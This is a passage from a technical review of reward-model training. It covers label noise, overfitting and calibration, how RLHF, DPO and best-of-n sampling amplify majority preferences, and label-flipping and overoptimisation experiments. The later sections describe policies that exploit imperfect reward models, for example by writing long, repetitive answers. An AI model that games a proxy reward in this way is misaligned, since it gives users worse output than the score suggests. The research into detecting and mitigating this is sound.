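Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on labels sampled from a larger reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities. With the standard loss, the models began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. They propose iterative data smoothing, which gradually replaces the hard labels with the model's own predicted probabilities. They attribute the overfitting to chance variation in the labels for rarely compared items, but acknowledge that systematic bias in preference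 data could contribute.

### What model size changes

In the three-response example, every response has its own score, so nothing learned from the thousand comparisons can correct the single one. With a reward model for text, each pair of responses usually appears only once in the training data, but the model can learn from similar pairs. A small model that can detect only the length and warmth of a condolence note must give nearly the same margin to every pair that contrasts a short note with a warm one. If 70% of those labels favour the short note, the best margin is 0.85, however long training lasts. A larger model can also detect details that distinguish one pair from another, such as a particular phrase, and use them to fit each label separately, so its margins can keep growing.

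Extra capacity therefore lets a model fit every training label, but training time determines how far the margins grow. A large model stopped early in training may be less confident than a smaller one trained for longer.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied memorisation in reward models built on Llama 3.2, a family of open language models. They trained 25 models with 1 billion parameters on different subsets of each of two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. For every pair, they compared the average probability that the models gave to the preferred response when the pair was in the training data and when it was not. Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after the first of three training passes, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Five runs went on for ten passes, and the loss curves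 indicated that the models had memorised every training pair.

When the researchers repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the probabilities rose slightly on training pairs but not much on held-out ones. This fits the capacity argument, although the comparison covers only two sizes and the researchers did not measure calibration. They also updated only a small set of added parameters, about 2% of the total, and earlier work found that this method leads to less memorisation than full training.

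Verhoeven and colleagues found that confidence rose most on pairs where people had expressed a strong preference. If each pair had its own margin, training would instead push hardest on the labels that the model fitted worst. The training loss for PRISM included the strength of each preference, which may partly explain the result, but the same pattern appeared on Community Alignment, where the models had no direct access to preference strength. On PRISM, pairs about politically charged topics tended to have middling probabilities even when they were in the training data, so three passes did not make the models certain about every disputed pair.

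An earlier theorem gives conditions under which a large network learns what similar items have in common before it fits individual wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) assumes that the data form tight clusters, that all items in a cluster have the same true label, and that a limited fraction of the labels in each cluster is wrong. For two classes labelled −1 and 1, this fraction can be up to a quarter. Under these assumptions, a wide network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error, predicts the true label of every training item after a few steps, including the mislabelled ones.

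A network can fit a wrong label only by giving very different outputs to two nearly identical items. Li and colleagues prove that its weights must move a distance of at least roughly δ/ε to do this, where δ is the difference between the labels and ε is the distance between the items. Moving that far takes many more training steps than fitting the correct labels. In a test on handwritten digits, they replaced half of the training labels with random ones. A network with 4.8 million parameters eventually fitted nearly all of these labels, but when training stopped early, it gave almost every training image its original label.

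These results concern the network's final answer rather than its confidence. If 20% of the labels in a cluster of identical items are −1 when they should be 1, the output with the lowest squared error is the average label, 0.6. Rounding this to 1 corrects the wrong labels. But if the 20% are sincere minority votes, the unrounded output is more useful because it corresponds to the true majority share of 80%.

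### Accuracy can survive when confidence does not

In more recent experiments, fitting wrong labels did not always hurt accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on correctly labelled images of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs, plus images of 1,400 cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog", and tested them on new images of cats and dogs. Small and shallow networks got worse as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted every random label, and further training did little harm. The result was similar when the random labels were on other cats and dogs instead of cars, although some networks trained with squared error got visibly worse towards the end.

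They also solved a simpler model exactly, in which the features stay fixed and training minimises squared error. Whether early stopping helps depends on the balance between the capacity the model uses for the general rule and the capacity available for fitting individual labels. For one balance, training until the model fits every label is best as long as no more than about 26% of the labels are random. Above that level, stopping early improves accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point in the range they plotted. The calculation does not explain how deep networks arrive at a favourable balance.

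These findings weaken the case for early stopping as a way to protect accuracy in large networks, but they do not show that confidence stays well calibrated. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained with cross-entropy for up to 2,000 passes, accuracy levelled off while the training loss continued to fall. They attribute the fall to margins that kept growing after the networks had fitted all the random labels. They did not measure calibration, but if margins on new images also grow while accuracy stays constant, the model must eventually become overconfident, and a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice.

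### Choosing when to stop

The theorems show that a good stopping time exists, but their stopping rules depend on the true weights, which developers do not know. Wu and colleagues compare the training loss with the loss of the true weights, or of their most important components. Buna and colleagues stop when the weight vector is four times as long as the true one. In practice, developers monitor the loss on held-out labels, a method the theorems do not cover.

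Held-out loss is an imperfect guide to when to stop training because it combines calibration error, which correcting the model's probabilities can remove, with refinement error, which would remain after the best possible correction. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) shows that the two can reach their minimum at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss may minimise neither. It proposes stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the probabilities afterwards.

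The choice of held-out labels also affects the best stopping time. In the calculation with isolated pairs and a 70–30 split, the best stopping time was 0.7 when the training and test labels were both single votes. If both are majority votes from separate panels of five, they agree 73% of the time, and the best stopping time rises to 2.6. A developer who uses majority votes for both will therefore train for longer and get a model that is too confident about individual people's preferences.

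Reward models also differ from the models in these proofs because they start from the weights of a pretrained language model instead of from zero, and their features change during training. The number of independent features determines whether a linear model is guaranteed to be able to fit every label. A pretrained network's parameter count gives no comparable threshold, and the theory does not predict how many passes over a preference dataset will make a given reward model overconfident.

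## Theory: optimising a policy against split preferences

Suppose developers avoid both the distortion from majority votes and the overfitting from long training. Their reward model gives draft A, the shorter condolence note, a 70% chance of beating draft B, which matches the share of people who prefer A. The policy that maximises their training objective under this perfectly calibrated reward model can still write draft A 99.98% of the time.

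### From a 70% preference to a 99.98% policy

Written out for a single prompt, the quantity that policy training maximises, average reward minus the KL penalty, is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the reward of response y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give it. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

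r(y) − β [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a proof that no other policy does as well. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

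Now suppose that A and B are the only possible responses. Dividing π*(A) by π*(B) cancels Z, and a calibrated reward model's margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A. So

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The policy's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If β = 1 and the reference policy writes both drafts equally often, the policy writes A 70% of the time. But Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which makes the exponent somewhere between 10 and 100. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the results are:

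| Share of people who prefer A | Policy's probability of writing A | Policy writes B once in | Policy writes B once in (reward model trained on votes of five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 2.5 responses | 3.1 responses |
| 55% | 88% | 8.4 responses | 44 responses |
| 70% | 99.98% | 4,785 responses | 12.7 million responses |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 1 million responses | 1.3 trillion responses |

The penalty is too small to prevent this. Moving from an even split to writing A every time raises the average reward by half the margin, or 0.42. The KL divergence from the even split is ln 2, or 0.69, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07.

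The last column shows how the errors compound. With panels of five, A wins the majority vote 83.7% of the time, so the reward model learns a margin of 1.64 instead of 0.85. Majority voting nearly doubles the log-odds and policy training then multiplies them by ten, so the policy's log-odds are about 19 times the population's. The extra factor hardly matters for a 70% preference, because the policy was already nearly certain, but it matters more for close preferences. With a 55% preference, the policy writes A 97.7% of the time instead of 88%.

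Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, so rescaling the rewards before training the policy changes the exponent just as changing β would. The figures in the table are for rewards left on the scale that the reward model learned.

### Why minority preferences disappear

Slocum and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that standard preference training overweights the majority by orders of magnitude. They extend it to more than two responses by assuming that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley–Terry. The share of people who rank a response first then replaces p. In one of their examples, 55% of survey respondents choose a higher minimum wage as the best way to reduce income inequality, and the other three answers get 20%, 15% and 10%. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would choose the minimum wage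 99.996% of the time.

The same effect can make a model worse at solving problems. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. With β = 0.1, the policy would use coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts, so it would have only a 16% chance of trying them at least once in ten attempts. A policy that kept the 60–40 split would have a chance of over 99%.

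Slocum and colleagues also argue that if people don't mind which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the optimal policy will nearly always choose the same one. The formula only partly supports this. An exactly even preference leaves the reference policy's odds unchanged, and a 51% preference becomes 60% with β = 0.1. But with β = 0.01, the low end of the usual range, it becomes 98%, so a very slight preference is enough to almost eliminate one of the words.

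Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even with a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly, so better labels alone can't prevent it. They attribute it mainly to the other factor in the formula, the reference policy's odds. Suppose β = 1, so the exponent has no effect, and the reference policy writes draft B nine times as often as draft A. The optimal policy then writes A only 21% of the time, although 70% of people prefer it. If the reference policy never writes A, no finite reward can make the optimal policy write it. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same general family does not remove this bias.

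To see how uneven reference policies are, they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B, an open language model, and compared their probabilities under the model. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much less extreme. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and word fragments, and so tends to shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. But a large imbalance between two exact texts need not mean that the policy rarely produces one kind of response. Warm notes can be common as a group even if each of thousands of different warm notes is very improbable.

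The two explanations predict different kinds of error. A small β always favours the majority, whereas an uneven reference policy can favour either side. If the reference policy produces B nine times as often as A and β = 0.1, a 70% preference for A still leads to a policy that produces A 99.8% of the time. With a 55% preference, the reference policy's bias towards B outweighs the preference for A, and the policy produces A only 45% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also note in an appendix that with β = 0.1, any preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. They add that reward models often overfit, in which case β could correct their margins. However, correcting an overconfident reward model requires a β above 1. Undoing the effect of five-person votes on a 70% preference requires a β of 1.93, about twenty times the top of the usual range.

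Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward and describes the penalty as only opposing that goal. Without the penalty, a policy that only maximises reward always writes A, even if just 51% of people prefer it, which supports the second explanation. Slocum and colleagues object specifically to the use of a single β to set the strength of both parts of the KL penalty, a bonus for varied output and a pull towards the reference policy. Matching the population's shares requires a weight of 1 on the bonus, so their proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate weights.

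*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, based on a proof that every response the reference policy can generate keeps a probability above zero. The proof is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because a probability above zero can still be as small as one in a million. The proof also assumes finite rewards, a condition that DPO can violate.

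### DPO and pairs with a single label

DPO skips the reward model by turning the formula for the optimal policy around. It treats β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y, so the margin between two drafts becomes

m = β × [ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))]

Training then minimises the same cross-entropy loss as for a reward model, so the best margins are the same. For a 70–30 split, this produces the same policy as RLHF with a calibrated reward model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the best margin for a unanimous preference is infinite.

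Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that even a strong KL penalty has no effect when the margin is infinite. The policy's log-odds are the margin divided by β, which is still infinite for any β, so the optimal policy never produces the losing draft. This can happen even when the population is split. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

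They demonstrated the problem with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair: the first response beat the other two, and the second beat the third. They trained a policy with DPO for 18,000 steps, starting from a uniform reference policy, and repeated the experiment ten times for each penalty strength. At every strength, the policy converged to always choosing the first response. A policy trained with their own variant, which replaces the log-odds with the preference probability, stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The demonstration has three parameters and no text, so it confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how far a language model would move towards always choosing one response.

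Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a similar result for larger datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter. They observe that β can limit how fast training approaches the extreme policy but can't change where it ends. The earlier formula for the growth of a single margin illustrates this. If gradient descent adjusts one pair's log-odds directly, the only change is that β² multiplies the training time:

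m + e^m = 1 + β²t

With β = 10, a hundred times the top of the usual range, the policy gives A a probability of 72% at t = 100, 80% at t = 10,000 and 86% at t = 1,000,000, and the probability never stops rising. If the pair had kept its ten votes, seven for A and three for B, the same β would hold the probability at 52%. β therefore determines the final policy when the labels are split, but only how fast the probability rises when there is a single label.

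A policy can also lower DPO's loss without writing more responses like draft A. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two drafts' probabilities, so it falls even when both drafts become less likely, as long as B's probability shrinks by a larger factor. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policies with the lowest possible loss include some that give nearly all their probability to responses that appear nowhere in the dataset. Such a policy makes A far more likely than B but almost never writes either.

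In principle RLHF has the same weakness, because a reward model that perfectly fits one label per pair also has infinite margins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, and that the resulting underfitting protects the policy. Once the margins are finite, β affects the policy again. A margin of 2.18, which corresponds to a 90% preference, gives a policy that writes A 90% of the time with β = 1 and 55% with β = 10. At the usual β of 0.1 or less, the policy would still write A almost every time.

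### Best-of-n uses only the ranking

Best-of-n sampling can make responses equally one-sided without using the size of the margins. Suppose that half of the reference policy's drafts resemble A and half resemble B, and that the reward model scores every draft like A higher. The system returns a draft like B only if all n drafts are like B, which happens with probability 0.5^n, or 6% for n = 4 and 0.02% for n = 12. Best-of-12 is therefore about as one-sided as the KL-penalised optimum for a 70% preference with β = 0.1. But it is just as one-sided for a 51% preference, for which the KL-penalised policy would write A only 60% of the time.

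*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of best-of-n responses and shows that it doesn't change under any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order. Dividing all rewards by two, or softening a reward model's probabilities with temperature scaling, therefore has no effect on which response is chosen. Overconfident margins also do no harm in best-of-n sampling, unless the errors behind them also change the ranking. Wrong labels can change the ranking, but taking the majority vote on a single pair can't if there are enough votes, because it preserves which response most people prefer.

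Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most n, according to the formula that Sessa and colleagues derive. With n = 12, a response that the reference policy writes once in 1,000 times therefore appears at most 1.2% of the time. The KL-penalised optimum has no such cap. Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is itself the optimum of a KL-penalised problem with β = 1/(n − 1), in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of the share of reference responses that score no higher. They conjecture that relying on ranks makes the method harder to exploit.

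A reward model can be good for one method and poor for another because best-of-n depends only on how the model ranks responses, while RLHF also depends on the sizes of the differences between their rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n. In RLHF, the same model can do worse than a less accurate one.

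*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that, when rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold, best-of-n comes close to the KL-constrained optimum as n grows. That optimum fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy, instead of fixing β. Developers who fix this distance and halve every margin must also halve β to reach the same distance, and they end up with the same policy. Shrinking all of a reward model's margins by the same factor therefore makes the policy less certain only if β stays the same. Shrinking the margins of disputed pairs more than those of clear ones can change the policy even when the distance is fixed.

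### How close real training comes to the optimum

The 99.98% figure describes the best policy for the objective, and developers usually stop long before reaching it. An idealised case shows what stopping early does. If every response has its own parameter and training follows the natural policy gradient, a smoothed version of reinforcement learning, the policy at time t has the same form as the optimum, but the exponent 1/β is replaced by

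(1 − e^(−βt)) / β

With β = 0.1, this exponent is 1 at t = 1.05, 5 at t = 6.9 and 9.9 at t = 46. Starting from an even reference policy and stopping at t = 1.05 would therefore match every preference exactly. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the target of training is itself biased. In the idealised case, they are right about the bias from the reference policy, whose odds stay in the formula at full strength throughout training. But early stopping can remove the bias from the exponent, by ending training when the exponent reaches 1. Real policies share parameters between responses and learn from noisy samples, so the exponent can't be worked out from the number of training steps.

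Some evidence suggests that DPO in particular stops well short. Wills and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which methods such as DPO often produced only modest gains in preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Wills and colleagues suggest that the reference policy may be part of the reason. DPO raises the odds of the preferred response over the other one, relative to the reference policy. If those odds started at one in a million, even a large increase can leave the other response more likely.

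A trained policy can also be more concentrated than the 1/β formula implies, because the formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where each response is either valid or invalid, for which the ideal policy would keep all the valid responses in the reference policy's proportions. If the network can't represent that policy and β is small, the paper predicts qualitatively that training will drift towards a policy that repeats very few valid responses.

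### Certainty about what to say and confidence in a claim

A policy that nearly always writes draft A may be what its developers want. If they know nothing about the user, writing A every time pleases 70% of people, while writing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time pleases 58%. The case for always writing A is stronger if the three votes for B were careless clicks, because then A is the better draft for everyone. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the effect to a majority vote that filters out random error. In the public preference data they trained on, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to noise.

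The filtering works only if errors are less common than correct judgments. When 55% of annotators believe the same false claim, a policy with β = 0.1 makes the claim 88% of the time. The formula contains only the overall share of votes, so it amplifies the majority preference in the same way whether the split comes from a shared mistake, a difference in taste or random careless clicks.

The policy's 99.98% is the probability that it writes draft A, not its confidence in any claim in draft A. A policy can be almost certain to answer a question with "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912". Preference training can affect such wording separately from the facts. If 55% of annotators prefer an answer without the hedge and β = 0.1, the policy drops the hedge 88% of the time, whether or not the date is right.

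Multiple-choice questions connect the two kinds of certainty, because the response is a single letter and researchers read its probability as the model's confidence in the answer. Slocum and colleagues predict that preference training will make these probabilities overconfident. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the reference policy gives the one it favours a 60% probability and is right 60% of the time. Annotators who can't tell which answer is right prefer the favoured one by 55 to 45, perhaps because it sounds more familiar. With β = 0.1, training raises the policy's probability for that answer to 92%, while its accuracy stays at 60%. If the annotators can recognise right answers, accuracy rises along with confidence, and the formula alone doesn't determine which rises more. The prediction also assumes that what a policy learns from comparisons of whole responses carries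 over to the probabilities of single letters.

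## Experiments that flip labels and vary model size and optimisation

Experiments on real preference datasets have found that wrong labels make reward models less confident. Shen and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in randomly chosen training pairs from four public datasets. As the share of swapped pairs rose, the reward models' predictions moved towards 50%. With 30% of the labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses and rankings both come from AI models, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 to 0.086. In theory, wrong labels should instead make a reward model overconfident if training lasts long enough, because the model becomes as certain about them as about the right ones.

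### How flips shrink a margin

If a share p of the labels favours draft A, and each label then flips with probability ε, the share that favours A afterwards is

p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With a flip rate of 30%, a 95% preference becomes 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 68%.

| Preference for A (margin) | After 10% flips | After 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (0.41) | 58% (0.32) | 54% (0.16) |
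| 70% (0.85) | 66% (0.66) | 58% (0.32) |
| 95% (2.94) | 86% (1.82) | 68% (0.75) |
| 99% (4.60) | 89% (2.11) | 70% (0.83) |

Random flips at a rate ε below 50% don't change which response most labels favour, but they shrink every margin to at most 1 − 2ε of its earlier size, and strong preferences shrink most. Majority voting widens margins instead. A vote of five raises a 70% preference to 84%, while a 30% flip rate lowers it to 58%. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the drop from 70% to 58% would make the optimal policy write draft A 96% of the time instead of 99.98%.

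The formula describes a reward model that learns what similar pairs have in common, so that wrong labels partly cancel right ones, rather than a network that memorises each label separately. Whether a model does more of one or the other depends on how many passes it makes over the data, and Shen and colleagues do not state that number. Their results look like those of models that had not memorised much.

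Flipping labels also adds to the errors already in a dataset. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random brings the total error rate to 40%. In the experiments, predictions collapsed towards 50% fastest for HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements published by Anthropic, and LMSYS, a set of votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

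### What the fall in calibration error means

The two ECE figures come from a reward model built on Llama2-7B-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues computed them on RewardBench, a public benchmark that designates one winner in each pair of responses, not on UltraFeedback or flipped labels. The figures therefore measure calibration against hard labels on unfamiliar pairs.

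Pulling predictions towards 50% can lower ECE only if the model was overconfident before. The result therefore indicates that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident on RewardBench, and that the flips offset some or all of this. The noisy model may still have been poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is right on 75% of pairs with an average confidence of 93%, which gives an ECE of 0.18. If flips lower its confidence to 67%, as the formula would predict, and its accuracy stays at 75%, the ECE falls to 0.08. The model is now underconfident, but ECE does not show the change of direction.

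At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, so a model can do no better than predict 50% for every pair. Its ECE can then fall to zero even though its predictions are useless.

### Confidence falls faster than accuracy

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on the full HH-RLHF dataset, with 160,800 training pairs and flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The reward models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu trained each for one pass over the data and tested them all on the same 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels.

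Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model was still more than 61% accurate with 30% flipped. Confidence was much more sensitive to the flips. With no labels flipped, 39% of the test predictions were both correct and highly confident. With 50% flipped, almost none were, and highly confident errors had not become more common. Developers who monitored only accuracy could easily miss a moderate amount of label noise.

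Wu fitted a curve to the average margin and estimated that it halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's figure is plausible under the flip formula, which predicts that the margin of a 95% preference halves at a flip rate of about 15%. The larger model's figure is too high for the formula, which predicts that every margin falls to half or less by a flip rate of 25%. It is also an interpolation, since Wu trained no models at flip rates between 30% and 50%. Wu suggests that the larger model's capacity made it more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate.

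Random flips had a systematic side effect, raising the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 without flips to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. As the labels became less informative about quality, the model relied more on length, which is easy to detect.

Which labels were flipped also mattered. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the smaller model disagreed with its clean counterpart on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins raised this to 40% and nearly destroyed the signal in both models. If people had split evenly on the small-margin pairs, reversing them would have changed little, because an even split stays even when reversed. The damage suggests that many of these pairs had a clear winner even though the model gave them small margins.

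### Do larger reward models suffer more?

Shen and colleagues give the share of its best accuracy that each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-350m (350 million parameters) | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama-1B (1 billion) | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama2-7B (7 billion) | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
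| Llama2-7B-chat (7 billion) | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it leaves about 55%. The model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Llama2-7B lost more of its accuracy than the 350-million-parameter model on all four datasets, and by far the most on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. This fits the idea that a larger network has more capacity to memorise wrong labels. But the 1-billion-parameter model kept more of its accuracy than the 350-million-parameter one on every dataset, so the losses do not grow steadily with size. Llama2-7B-chat has as many parameters as Llama2-7B, yet it kept 92.7% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, more than any other model. This further weakens the capacity explanation. Its developers had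 already trained it with RLHF, partly on HH-RLHF, so it may have needed to learn less from the flipped labels. On LMSYS, however, it kept the least of the four models.

Wu's comparison suggests the opposite, since the larger model's margins held up better. Neither experiment isolates the effect of size, because the models come from different families with different pretraining. Shen and colleagues also give no error bars for these accuracies.

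### Optimising against a reward model with perfect labels

To find out how wrong labels affect a policy, researchers need a measure of true quality that they can compute for thousands of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' responses with the gold model.

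Their labels contained no random errors, because the response with the higher gold score always won. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the curve

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and then declines, which is overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the formula has ln d in place of the second d. Larger reward models reached higher gold rewards. The size of the policy made little difference to overoptimisation: policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence.

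Penalising KL divergence did not improve the gold reward a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their analysis also shows why random error in the scores cannot explain overoptimisation by itself. Suppose the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the learned score:

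fraction = Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, the fraction is 75%. Optimisation is less effective than it appears, but it never lowers the true reward. The true reward can fall only if there is another kind of error, such as noise with a different distribution or a systematic preference for length.

Removing random errors from labels does not calibrate them, because a pair that the gold model rates as 51 to 49 gets the same label as one it rates as 99 to 1. A majority vote from a very large panel would have the same effect. Gao and colleagues recognised this and used soft labels to rescale their reward models' margins after the experiments. The rescaling had no effect on best-of-n sampling.

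### Adding wrong labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated this design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, making five passes over labels for 46,000 prompts. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The policies used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

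The remedy they tested was an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same labels but with different random starting values and data order. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the average score
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the five

With the 44-million-parameter models and best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were flipped (70% in the paper's abstract). Optimising the ensemble's lowest score or its variance-penalised score avoided overoptimisation, but optimising its plain average did not when the labels were noisy.

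In PPO, a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward. With an ensemble's lowest or variance-penalised score, a penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced that reward. The results were similar in a further test with 35% of the labels flipped.

The jump from 30% to 75% exaggerates how much more ensembles help when labels are noisy. If noise lowers the reward that a single model achieves, the same absolute gain becomes a larger percentage: raising a score from 1.0 to 1.3 is a 30% gain, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain. Coste and colleagues also measured how often the gold model preferred a response chosen with the ensemble to one chosen with a single reward model. For the variance-penalised score, the results were:

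| Reward model size | Labels flipped | Win rate, best-of-12,500 | Win rate, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| 44 million | 25% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 7 million | 25% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

By this measure, noise made little difference to how much an ensemble of 44-million-parameter models helped. Ensembling helped the largest models most in best-of-n sampling, which could mean individual large models had learned more errors of their own. But the win rates for the largest and smallest models cover only noisy labels, so they cannot separate the effect of noise from that of size.

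Noise also increased the variance between the five models' scores. When PPO optimised the average score, the variance grew to about two and a half times its starting value, but with the variance penalty it rose by only about 20%. Disagreement between models reflects a kind of uncertainty that a single model's probability does not capture. It makes the policy's errors easier to detect, but all five models saw the same flipped labels, so an error they all learned would not increase the variance.

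Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with clean labels, which is partly why they used noisy labels when replicating Gao and colleagues' results. In their sample outputs, PPO policies trained against single reward models wrote very long and repetitive answers. This fits Wu's finding that reward models trained on noisier labels rely more on length.

Wu also tested best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses, using the reward model trained on unflipped labels as the gold model. Gains in gold reward shrank as the flip rate rose, and at a 50% flip rate, choosing among 64 responses was no better than picking one at random. The noisy reward model's score for the chosen response kept rising with n, but this would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 draws tends to be larger than the highest of two.

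### When errors fall on close pairs

Two other experiments made errors more likely when two responses were similar in quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs. In one version, the higher-scoring response always won. In the other, they sampled each label using the gold model's Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They call the sampled labels noisy, but only those labels would teach a reward model how strong the gold model's preferences are.

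The study measures gold reward and not calibration, so it cannot show this advantage. Its main result concerns how much data is needed to support a given amount of optimisation. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average gain in reward is at most

s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2aM)})

Here K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of comparisons, and a is the share of all responses that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K cannot raise this limit unless M also increases.

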